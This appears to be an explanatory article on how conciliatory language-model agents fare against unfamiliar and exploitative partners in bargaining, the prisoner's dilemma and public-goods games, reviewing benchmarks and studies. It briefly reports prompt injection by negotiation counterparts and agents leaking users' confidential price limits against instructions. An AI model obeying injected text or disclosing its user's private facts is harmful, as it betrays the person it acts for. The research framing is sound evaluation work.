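# Conciliatory language agents against unseen and exploitative bargaining partners

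## Why the partner decides whether conciliation pays

A language agent is a program in which a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, chooses what to do next. The model reads a text description of the situation and writes a reply, which the surrounding software turns into an action such as a message, a purchase or a price offer. Such agents have begun to deal with one another, for instance as buyer and seller. A conciliatory agent tends to concede or cooperate to reach agreement. Whether this helps the person it acts for depends heavily on its bargaining partner, and developers rarely know in advance who that will be.

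Developers can make an agent conciliatory by instruction, by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. Instruction takes the least effort. The developer tells the model to look for compromise in the system prompt, the text it reads before the conversation starts. Fine-tuning trains the model further to imitate transcripts of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many negotiations, a formula scores each outcome, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more frequent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compared some of these methods for one disposition and found that fine-tuning often worked better than careful prompting. Language models can also be conciliatory by default. In the bargaining experiments of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they made concessionary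 offers, apparently to reach agreement, while humans leaned towards fair exchange.

Conciliatory agents are desirable because two stubborn ones can harm each other. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) includes a dispute between two language agents over a refund and a pair of hostile reviews. Each demands that the other withdraw its review first, and late in the exchange one complains, "Your stubbornness is costing us both". Agents can be stubborn in ordinary shopping too. Buyer agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) often kept pushing for a discount after the seller had stated its minimum price, and weaker models on small budgets did this the most.

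*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome between parties with partly shared interests in which someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. This definition covers both failed sales and wars. The same work suggests that developers might reduce vengefulness, or a bias towards seeing every gain as someone else's loss, by changing the training data or the training process. Greater intelligence alone will probably not prevent conflict. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that competent agents can still fail to agree because they have made incompatible hard-line commitments, hold different ideas of fairness or misjudge each other's intentions.

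### A buyer who closes a quarter of the gap

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 200 dollars for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 300. These limits are called reservation prices. The difference between them, 100 dollars, is the surplus, or the total gain from a deal, and the price determines how the two sides split it. The buyer opens at 200 and the seller at 300, and in each round the buyer closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

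If the seller is a copy that does the same from its own end, the positions move to 225 and 275, then to 237.50 and 262.50. The gap halves every round and the two converge on 250, with 50 each. If the seller never moves, the buyer's first five offers are 225, 243.75, 257.81, 268.36 and 276.27. The buyer keeps about 24 of the 100 if the seller accepts the fifth offer, and less than 6 if the seller waits for the tenth. In general, a buyer who closes a fraction *c* of the gap per round against such a seller has 100 × (1 − *c*)ⁿ left after *n* rounds.

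The buyer earned 24 by conceding, while a buyer as rigid as the seller would have earned nothing, so conceding was not clearly a mistake. But it also gives a seller who could have conceded a reason not to. Against this buyer, such a seller earns 76 by refusing to move and only 50 by meeting halfway.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measured the same quantities in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations. Five models, all from 2025 or earlier, bargained in both roles against every model, including themselves, over the same 600 listings. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, giving up an average of 0.67 of its remaining surplus per round, compared with 0.25 in the bicycle example. It got 24.3% of the surplus, the lowest share of any buyer (the similarity to the 24 above is a coincidence). More surprisingly,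 given how quickly it conceded, it also closed the fewest deals, reaching agreement in 86.4% of the negotiations where a mutually profitable price existed.

Five models are a small sample, and nobody varied Flash's readiness to concede while holding its other abilities constant. Flash may have conceded fast and closed few deals because it was a weaker bargainer overall, although it did well as a seller. A comparison within the same tournament provides stronger evidence. As the seller, OpenAI's o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Flash and 67.7% from a copy of itself. The seller and the goods were the same, so the difference of about 20 points came from the change of buyer.

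*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) studies a related setting, in which one agent asks for a resource that another holds. The amount handed over seems to depend more on which agent holds the resource than on how the other asks for it. Every asker faced every holder, so a statistical model could estimate how much of the variation in amounts came from each side. The holder's identity accounted for 22% of the variation and the asker's for 4%, excluding the agents most likely to inflate the difference.

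### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Real bargaining mixes persuasion, arithmetic and patience, so many experiments use a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the conventional payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

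In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game like this, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does, is called a social dilemma. In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly. This makes reciprocity possible, because a player can cooperate with those who cooperate and stop cooperating with those who do not.

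Tit-for-tat is the simplest reciprocal rule. It cooperates in the first round and from then on copies whatever the partner did in the round before. Over ten rounds the arithmetic runs as follows:

- Always-cooperate against always-defect ends 0 to 50.
- Tit-for-tat against always-defect ends 9 to 14. It loses the first round 0 to 5, and then both sides defect nine times for 1 point each.
- Tit-for-tat against its own copy ends 30 to 30, exactly what two unconditional cooperators would get.

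Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat scores one point less than it would by defecting from the start, because it cooperates in the first round. An unconditional cooperator scores nothing. The two rules behave identically when each plays a copy of itself, since both cooperate in every round.

Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited researchers around 1980 to submit programs for a tournament of this game. It scored the most points in that tournament and in a larger second one without beating any opponent head to head, because it can never outscore the player whose moves it copies. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalyzed the scores of the first tournament, changing only which programs met. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups, with a final among the group winners, in all 756,756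 possible ways. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and another program won 30%. When they kept only the top eight programs, none of which ever defected first, tit-for-tat tied for last place, although its rule was the same.

### Five kinds of test partner

In self-play an agent plays copies of itself, while in cross-play it plays agents that were built or trained separately. Self-play is easy to arrange and shows whether an agent's disposition can sustain cooperation at all, but it shows almost nothing about exploitation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that cooperated 100% of the time with their copies in the prisoner's dilemma. When paired with a small model of 8 billion parameters that mostly defected, every one of them ended up in mutual defection. The larger models at least stopped giving, but self-play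 could not have shown that they would, because a model that kept cooperating with a defector would have had the same record against its copies.

Copies also share a notion of what is fair, which strangers may not. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied games with more than one reasonable agreement. In one of them, the players get 4 and 1 if both pick the first option, 2 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they pick differently. The first option has the larger total, but the second is more equal. Small neural networks that had trained together settled on one option or the other. Networks that had trained separately towards different ideals of fairness often failed to coordinate, although the same algorithms cooperated with strangers in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then built agents that could switch from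 one ideal to the other, which prevented many of these failures. But a flexible agent ends up playing by its partner's ideal when the partner accepts only one. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between avoiding breakdowns and resisting rigid partners as fundamental.

**Scripted partners.** A partner that follows a fixed rule behaves identically in every run, so any change in the outcome comes from the agent under test. The choice of script affects what the test can reveal. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with three scripted partners: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the ten rounds. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the single defection, but it resumed cooperating in the third round when the prompt mentioned that the other player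 sometimes makes mistakes. The always-defect script could not have revealed this difference, because forgiving and unforgiving players look the same against a partner that never returns to cooperation.

A script cannot talk, adapt or find a flaw that its author did not think of. Writing one at all is hard for a game that depends on free conversation, such as the coin-sharing game Trust-and-Split.

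Hardball negotiators use pressure tactics during a negotiation. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents against counterparts that lowball, stonewall or invoke authority, and includes a cooperative counterpart for comparison. The open model Gemma-4-31B fell from 81 on the benchmark's measure of faithful success with the cooperative counterpart to 67 against lowballing and 56 against stonewalling. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 59 to 23 against stonewalling, while gpt-oss-120b rose slightly, from 40 to 44. Without the cooperative control, a low score could simply reflect incompetence. The largest average drop, 12 points, came from injection, in which the counterpart writes text meant to hijack the agent's instructions. That is a security failure, and a tester who pools it with the bargaining tactics will confuse softness in bargaining with gullibility to injected instructions.

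Tests also differ in what they hold out. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for a trained buyer on new items, against stronger sellers it had not met in training, and against adversarial seller personas. Using new items with the usual seller tests whether the buyer has memorised prices. Only the other two tests involve a held-out partner, meaning a partner or kind of partner absent from the agent's training.

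**Other model families.** Mixed pairings are closest to what an agent will meet in use, and they expose habits that work only between models of the same family. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) acknowledges that it cannot separate one model's quirks from general bargaining behaviour, because it used no scripted or cross-model partners. Results from mixed pairings are hard to interpret, however, because a new partner differs in skill as well as in disposition. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found preliminary evidence that teams of a stronger and a weaker model score between the two models' self-play results. Hanabi players all share the same goal, so a good score there is not evidence that an agent is safe with a partner who wants more for itself.

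**Learned exploiters.** The most demanding partner is one trained to exploit the agent. The tester freezes the agent so that it no longer learns, then uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent that maximises its own reward against it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method alongside scripted partners. The training approximates the best response, which is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given opponent. Any profitable trick the opponent finds is a real weakness in the agent, but if it finds none, the agent may be robust or the training may have been too short or poorly done.

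A best response can be cooperative. Against tit-for-tat, it is mostly to cooperate, and against some extortion strategies, which cooperate just often enough to keep the other side cooperating, it is to give in.

### Four measures

Self-play payoff is what the agent earns with a copy of itself. Cross-play payoff is what it earns with agents developed separately. An average cross-play payoff over many partners means little unless the partners are listed, as Axelrod's tournament shows. Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain at the agent's expense by playing a best response. The fourth measure is how differently the agent behaves towards cooperative and uncooperative partners, for example how often it cooperates with each.

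That difference has to come from what the agent does. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents modeled those preferences accurately early in their written reasoning, but the better-informed side did not reliably get better deals. Similarly, an agent could describe its partner as a cheat and still keep conceding.

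For the three simple rules, ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma give these values:

| Rule | Points with a copy | Points with always-defect | Best responder's points, then the rule's own | Cooperation with a cooperator, then with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50, 0 | 100%, 100% |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10, 10 | 0%, 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 32, 27 | 100%, 10% |

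The score of 32 against tit-for-tat comes from cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when no retaliation can follow. The defection depends on knowing which round is last, and it lowers tit-for-tat's score by 3 points.

In two-player games such as chess or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A tester can measure an agent's exploitability by how far it falls short of that payoff. Piche and colleagues note that such a worst-case guarantee is not straightforward to define in games like these, where both sides can gain together, and they rely on trials with greedy and learning opponents instead. They call an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative.

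Always-defect passes any test for exploitation, because no partner can push it below 1 point per round or earn more than 1 point per round from it. If a tester brought only defectors, it would outscore tit-for-tat by 10 points to 9. But it also earns only 10 with its copy, where tit-for-tat earns 30, and 14 with tit-for-tat, where a cooperative player would earn 30. It avoids exploitation by giving up nearly all the benefit of dealing with others. The bicycle seller who never moves has the same problem when the buyer never moves either. The seller stays at 300, the buyer stays at 200, and they make no deal.

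## Production models with partners who give nothing back

A developer who needs an agent will often start from a production model, which a company has released for general use. Such models tend to cooperate with copies of themselves even without training in bargaining. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether five of them also take account of the stakes and the other players' behavior. The models, all of a kind that a business might run in large numbers, were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. In 3,950 games, none of the five consistently played its best response. Two kept giving to partners who gave nothing, even after giving had become pointless.

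### A shared target and a risk of losing everything

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and afterwards everyone sees what everyone gave. The group needs 120 units by the end. If it gets there, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, a lottery destroys everyone's remaining money with a probability *p*, which the players know from the start. A player who has contributed *x* units in total can therefore expect to end with

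- 40 − *x* if the pool reaches 120,
- (1 − *p*) × (40 − *x*) if it does not.

The simplest way to reach the target is for everyone to give 2 units per round, the fair share. Each player then gives 20 and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, or 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two plans are worth the same when *p* is one half. The group does best by reaching the target exactly when *p* is higher, and by giving nothing when it is lower. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium whenever *p* is below 1. One player can add at most 40 of the 120 units, so a player whose partners give nothing only loses money by contributing.

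In the first experiment, copies of one model filled all six seats, at eleven risk levels from 0% to 100%. Four of the models gave roughly the fair share at every positive risk, and Grok 4.20 gave between 29 and 40 units. In the original version of this experiment, by contrast, human groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

A very cautious player might pay 20 units to remove even a 10% chance of losing everything, so the flat contributions do not prove that the models ignored the risk. But every model except GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the five, also contributed at zero risk, where players keep their money whether or not the pool reaches 120. Caution cannot explain those contributions.

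The prompt may have encouraged this. It called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and never told the player what to aim for. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the loaded words with neutral ones, the same four models still gave at least 18 units at zero risk. The researchers then added an opening that said "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table gives the average contribution per player, out of 40, before and after both changes.

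| Model | Original prompt, risk 0 | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.9 | Selfish goal, risk 0 | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
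| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The selfish goal almost ended the pointless giving by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but had little effect on Grok 4.20. It did not make most of the models weigh the risk; only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk to the fair share at 90%. The drop in pointless giving could give developers some reassurance, since it took only one added sentence, but Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal, and only with copies of the same model.

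Three of the models could calculate which plan was better but did not play accordingly. In separate calls during the game, the researchers asked whether a player would earn more on average by giving 2 every round and reaching the target or by giving nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly favoured giving nothing every time at 10% risk and never at 90%. Yet in those same games it contributed nearly as much at 10% risk (20.2 units) as at 90% (21.4 units). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna showed much the same gap between their answers and their contributions. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar gap in bargaining.

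### Habit and reciprocity look alike among copies

Suppose one agent gives 2 units every round whatever happens, and another gives 2 in the first round and then matches the average of the other players. Six copies of the first agent contribute 120 units in total and keep 20 each. Six copies of the second do the same in every round, just as tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look identical in the prisoner's dilemma when each plays against copies of itself.

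The two agents are easy to tell apart when they are placed with five partners who give nothing. The agent with the habit gives 20 units in total, while the matching agent gives 2 in the first round and nothing after that. With five partners who always give 4, the agent with the habit still gives 20, but the matching agent gives 38.

Success rates among copies can hide even larger differences in how models contribute. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 reached the target in all 110 of their self-play games, but Gemini players had 20 units left on average and Grok players had 5. Grok's groups usually reached the 120-unit target by the seventh round and kept contributing. Qwen3-235B gave 2 units a round for nine rounds, then nothing in the last round in 95% of cases, and reached the target in 2 of 110 games.

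### Partners that follow a script

Huynh and colleagues next seated one model with five scripted partners in 1,000 games. The partners always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group. Those that copied gave the allowed amount closest to the other seats' average in the previous round. The model did not know about the scripts but could see every past move.

A player with three options in ten rounds has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of moves. The researchers computed the payoff of every one against each script and at each risk level, so the best response here is exact:

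- Beside partners who always give 0, the pool can never exceed 40, and the best response is to give nothing.
- Beside partners who always give 4, the pool reaches 120 without the model, and the best response is again to give nothing.
- Beside partners who always give 2, the pool stops at 100 unless the model adds 20. The best response is 20 when the risk is above one half and nothing when it is below.

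The copying partners behaved the same as the partners who always give 2. Each of them averages the gifts of four others who gave 2 and one model that gave 0, 2 or 4. The average is 1.6, 2 or 2.4, and the closest allowed amount is always 2. None of the scripts punishes a player who gives too little, so the experiment shows how models treat freeloaders and generous partners but not partners who retaliate.

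The next table shows what each model gave and how far its expected payoff fell below that of the best response, averaged over five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Model | Given when partners give 0 | When they give 2 | When they give 4 | Payoff lost when partners give 0 | When they give 2 | When they give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 15.3 |
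| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 32.9 |

The models gave something in every one of the 1,000 games. They matched the best response in 186 games, and in all of those the best response happened to be the fair share, which most of the models give by default.

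An agent that does not know its partners may have good reason to give early, either to find out who they are or to encourage them, but this reason no longer applies once the target is out of reach. With partners who give nothing, that usually happens after the sixth round, when the target would be missed even if all six players gave the maximum from then on. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped giving at that point, while Qwen3-235B gave another 12.1 units per game and Grok 4.20 another 11.1. Those two models also kept giving with generous partners after the pool had reached 120. Some of this extra giving may be due to bad arithmetic, since the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total.

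The three models that stopped giving were not clearly reciprocating. This script doesn't show whether a player stopped because it resented freeloaders or because it noticed that the target was out of reach. Play with the generous partners is better evidence, since a reciprocal agent would have given them more than the fair share and all three models gave less. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite comes close to a simple rule of giving 2 units until giving can no longer affect whether the target is met. That rule would give a total of 12 units with either kind of partner, and the model gave 13.9 and 10.9.

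Qwen3-235B gave more beside partners who gave nothing (29.9 units) than beside partners who gave their share (18.1 units). This made it exploitable, and at 10% risk each freeloader could expect to finish about 27 units ahead of it. It was also unreliable for partners who cooperated. It again dropped out in the last round and left the group 2 units short in 47 of 50 games, so most of the 18.1 units were wasted too.

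Older models show similar differences between families in two-player games. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), Llama2, Llama3 and GPT3.5 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama2 and GPT3.5 rarely retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

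A random opponent does not react to the agent's moves, so forgiving it earns nothing. With the payoffs from the previous section, defecting against an opponent that cooperates 80% of the time earns an average of 4.2 points per round, while cooperating earns 2.4. This is why Llama3 was closer to the best response, but the same behaviour would have scored poorly against tit-for-tat.

### Groups of mixed models

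Huynh and colleagues also grouped every pair of models together in every possible split, for 1,500 games. All players in a group face the same pool and the same lottery, so the rules alone mean that a player who gives less than another can expect to finish ahead of them. The exception is at a risk of 1, where a missed target leaves everyone with nothing. Grok 4.20 gave the most and finished between 8 and 15 units behind every other model it was grouped with.

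Grok's generosity also made other models give less. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start, contributing 10.5 units beside five Grok players compared with 19.1 beside five players of another model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell to 14.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.1, mostly because they stopped contributing once the pool was full. These groups nearly always reached the target, so the other models saved money at Grok's expense rather than putting the group at risk.

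Qwen3-235B did put groups at risk. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players never missed the target, but when one Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The typical group entered the last round with 108 units and needed 2 more from each player. In that position, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. No rounds remained for the Gemini players to make up the shortfall. Five Claude Haiku 4.5 players with one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games because Haiku's habit of contributing slightly too much had left some slack. These extra contributions can protect a group that includes unfamiliar partners, though they are wasted when every player is a copy of the same model.

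If people keep whichever agents earn the most, these payoffs also affect which models survive. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that tend to copy higher earners. In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen3-235B did best. At 90% risk, the surviving models in that population reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over at risks of 50% and 90%. When agents copied high earners only weakly, no model dominated the population of six.

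All the scripted and mixed games used the original prompt, which mentioned a "climate account" and stated no goal. Qwen3-235B might have stopped subsidising freeloaders if the prompt had told it to care only about its own money. The study ran ten games per condition and used only one kind of game, so it gives stronger evidence that a record of cooperation among copies of a model can mislead than it does for any ranking of the five models.

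### Bargaining on behalf of a user

In a negotiation, the other side can also bluff, stall and use whatever the agent tells it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark with hardball counterparts from the previous section. Seventeen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each acted for a simulated user in 1,435 test scenarios, negotiating over matters such as a medical bill, a delayed flight or a used item for sale. The other side was an institution in 13 of the 18 subject areas and another person's agent in the rest. The user sets a limit the agent must never exceed, a range in which it has to ask the user first, and facts it should keep private.

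Liu counts an episode as a faithful success if the agent stays within its authority, reveals nothing confidential, and either reaches a deal within the user's limit or walks away when no such deal exists. The models met this standard in 6% to 75% of episodes.

A formula sets the counterpart's offers. After each rejection or counter-offer, the counterpart closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its last offer and the most it will currently concede, much as the bicycle buyer did. That maximum rises if the agent produces relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or escalates by asking for a supervisor. If the agent reveals the user's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and stays there.

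Liu tested every negotiation under several tactics and compared each with a cooperative version of the same case, where average success was 38%. Lowball offers followed by slow concessions reduced success by 7 points, and stonewalling reduced it by 9. A stonewalling institution calls its offer final, falsely claims that there is nobody else to ask, and ignores evidence until the agent escalates by asking for a supervisor, which is always possible. Agents escalated in 56% of these episodes overall, with rates ranging from 7% for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to 75% for GLM-4.7-Flash. Qwen3.5-27B, whose success fell the most under stonewalling, escalated in only 30%, while Gemma-4-E4B escalated in 74% and its success did not fall. But escalating was not enough by itself. GLM-4.7-Flash did so most often and still succeeded in only 23% of stonewalled cases.

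False urgency, in which the counterpart says its offer is about to expire, and claimed authority, in which it invents a legal or policy cap, had no measurable effect. Average success changed by 0 and +1 points, respectively. Weak models had little room to fall, but the strongest, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, also held steady, succeeding in 82% of cooperative cases, 82% with false urgency and 83% with claimed authority. Under both tactics, the counterpart makes the same concessions as in the cooperative version and changes only its words. The models did worse when the counterpart actually conceded less. Injected instructions, the security problem mentioned earlier, did even more damage.

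Liu also ran simple rule-based agents through the same scenarios. One that never conceded succeeded in 13% of cases, mostly where walking away was right, and the counterpart broke off 97% of its negotiations. Two that conceded at a fixed rate, without evidence or escalation, succeeded in 13% and 15%. One that accepted the first offer always got a deal but went beyond the user's limit in 99% of cases. A careful agent that shared evidence, escalated, asked the user when necessary and kept the limit secret succeeded in 92%. In this benchmark, neither refusing to concede nor conceding readily helped much without the careful agent's other steps, although that agent benefited from some knowledge of how Liu had generated the scenarios.

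The best language model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, reached agreement as often as the careful agent, in 82% of cases, but on worse terms for the user. On a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the user's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get, Gemma averaged 0.32 and the careful agent 0.70.

Many models weakened the user's position by telling the counterpart the user's limit. The rate ranged from 2% to 80% of episodes across models, and 16 of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they went beyond it. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the careful agent's messages without changing its strategy, its average fell from 0.70 to 0.00. The same addition lowered two language models' results by about 0.3 in cases that otherwise ended in a clean deal. These estimates are high for today's conditions, because the scripted counterpart always exploits a revealed limit and current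 language models often fail to.

Telling the agent to distrust everyone did not solve the problem. Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a prompt from another benchmark that describes the other party as an adversarial stranger. Episodes with a confidential disclosure fell from 54% to 35%, but deals fell from 59% to 26% and faithful success from 30% to 23%. Liu tried only one prompt of this kind, on one model. Liu also tested no leading commercial models and ran the models in the study with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so newer agents may do considerably better.

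Not all models concede too easily. On a rigidity index in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators scored between 0.64 and 0.72, a buyer based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008, and a seller based on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74. Sellers based on several of the older OpenAI models often revealed the lowest price they would accept early in the negotiation, against their instructions.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares models with a theoretical standard instead of a human one. It uses auctions, markets and public goods games in which the equilibrium can be calculated. It finds that models concede more than they would at equilibrium and give way to strategic pressure and to anchoring, where the other side opens with an extreme number, such as a lowball offer, to pull them towards it. This fits Liu's results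 on lowballing, but distance from equilibrium is an imperfect sign of weakness. In the game with the 120-unit target, giving nothing is an equilibrium even at 90% risk, yet a group that jointly gives enough to reach the target earns five times as much.

### Unfamiliar co-players in the Concordia contest

The models discussed so far played with only a prompt. In the Concordia contest in late 2024, 25 teams wrote software around a model to make it cooperate well with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so differences in score came from the surrounding software, such as its memory or planning method.

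The agents acted in five kinds of simulated story. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. A separate program, the game master, decided the results of their actions. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 unseen scenarios with unfamiliar co-players. These co-players followed patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional cooperation.

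Each agent played two roles. As a resident, it played in a group made up mostly of its own copies, with a few outsiders. This tests whether the copies keep cooperating when someone who does not cooperate joins them. As a visitor, it was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. The two roles roughly correspond to the mixed groups above, where one Qwen player joined five Gemini players and a single player of one model played with five of another.

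The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent, and most of the others matched it or did worse. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 points. The top agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

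That last weakness matters for exploitation, because an agent that cannot discourage a freeloader has to either tolerate it or leave. The scores do not show which the agents did. Most of the co-players were open to cooperation. Only some of the final scenarios included co-players that were not, and Smith and colleagues do not report results for those scenarios separately. Gemma 2 was also a small model even by 2024 standards, and it sometimes produced text unrelated to the scenario.

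The contest gives direct evidence on the value of held-out partners. Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams may have overfitted their agents, tuning them to the settings and co-players they could practise with.

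## Friendly and aggressive instructions in large negotiation tests

The Concordia teams wrote memory and planning software around a fixed model. Most people who want a friendlier or tougher agent will simply ask for one in the prompt. Two large tests show how much such instructions achieve when the agents negotiate with partners that have their own instructions.

An instruction to be friendly can affect an agent's manner, such as whether it thanks the other side and asks what they need. It can also affect the prices and terms the agent accepts. The bicycle seller who never moves from 300 dollars could refuse every offer politely, and a rude seller could still drop to 200. Only an agent that concedes on prices or terms is conciliatory in the sense used so far.

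*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) places negotiators on two scales, warmth and dominance, which researchers can measure independently. Warmth covers empathy, concern for the other side and gentleness toward the people involved. It doesn't require conceding on price, so a very warm agent can still bargain hard.

### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and every prompt began by telling it to "pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation". Differences in the results therefore come from the entrants' instructions, not the model.

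The format was a round robin, in which every agent meets every other. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents played three new scenarios, and each pair met twice per scenario so that each agent could play both roles. The final therefore had 38,612 negotiations (197 × 196) per scenario, or 115,836 across all three. Including the preliminary round, there were 180,098 negotiations.

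In a round robin, all agents face nearly the same set of partners, so none wins by drawing easier ones. As in Axelrod's tournament, though, the results depend on which agents are entered. Entrants practised by having their own agents negotiate with each other, so most of the prompts they faced in the final were new to them, although they had already practised against the same underlying model.

One of the final scenarios was about price alone. A seller has a used chair that a store would buy for $40, and the buyer could get a similar chair at the store for $120. Any price in between is better for both sides than dealing with the store, so the surplus is $80. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the value an agent claimed by comparing its price with its alternative, and an agent that reached no deal scored zero.

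The other two scenarios were an employment contract and a rental contract. Each covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points, or 500 if the talks failed. The value created is the sum of both sides' points.

The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests, for example through advice on opening offers or answering counter-offers. One of the researchers also scored a random fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

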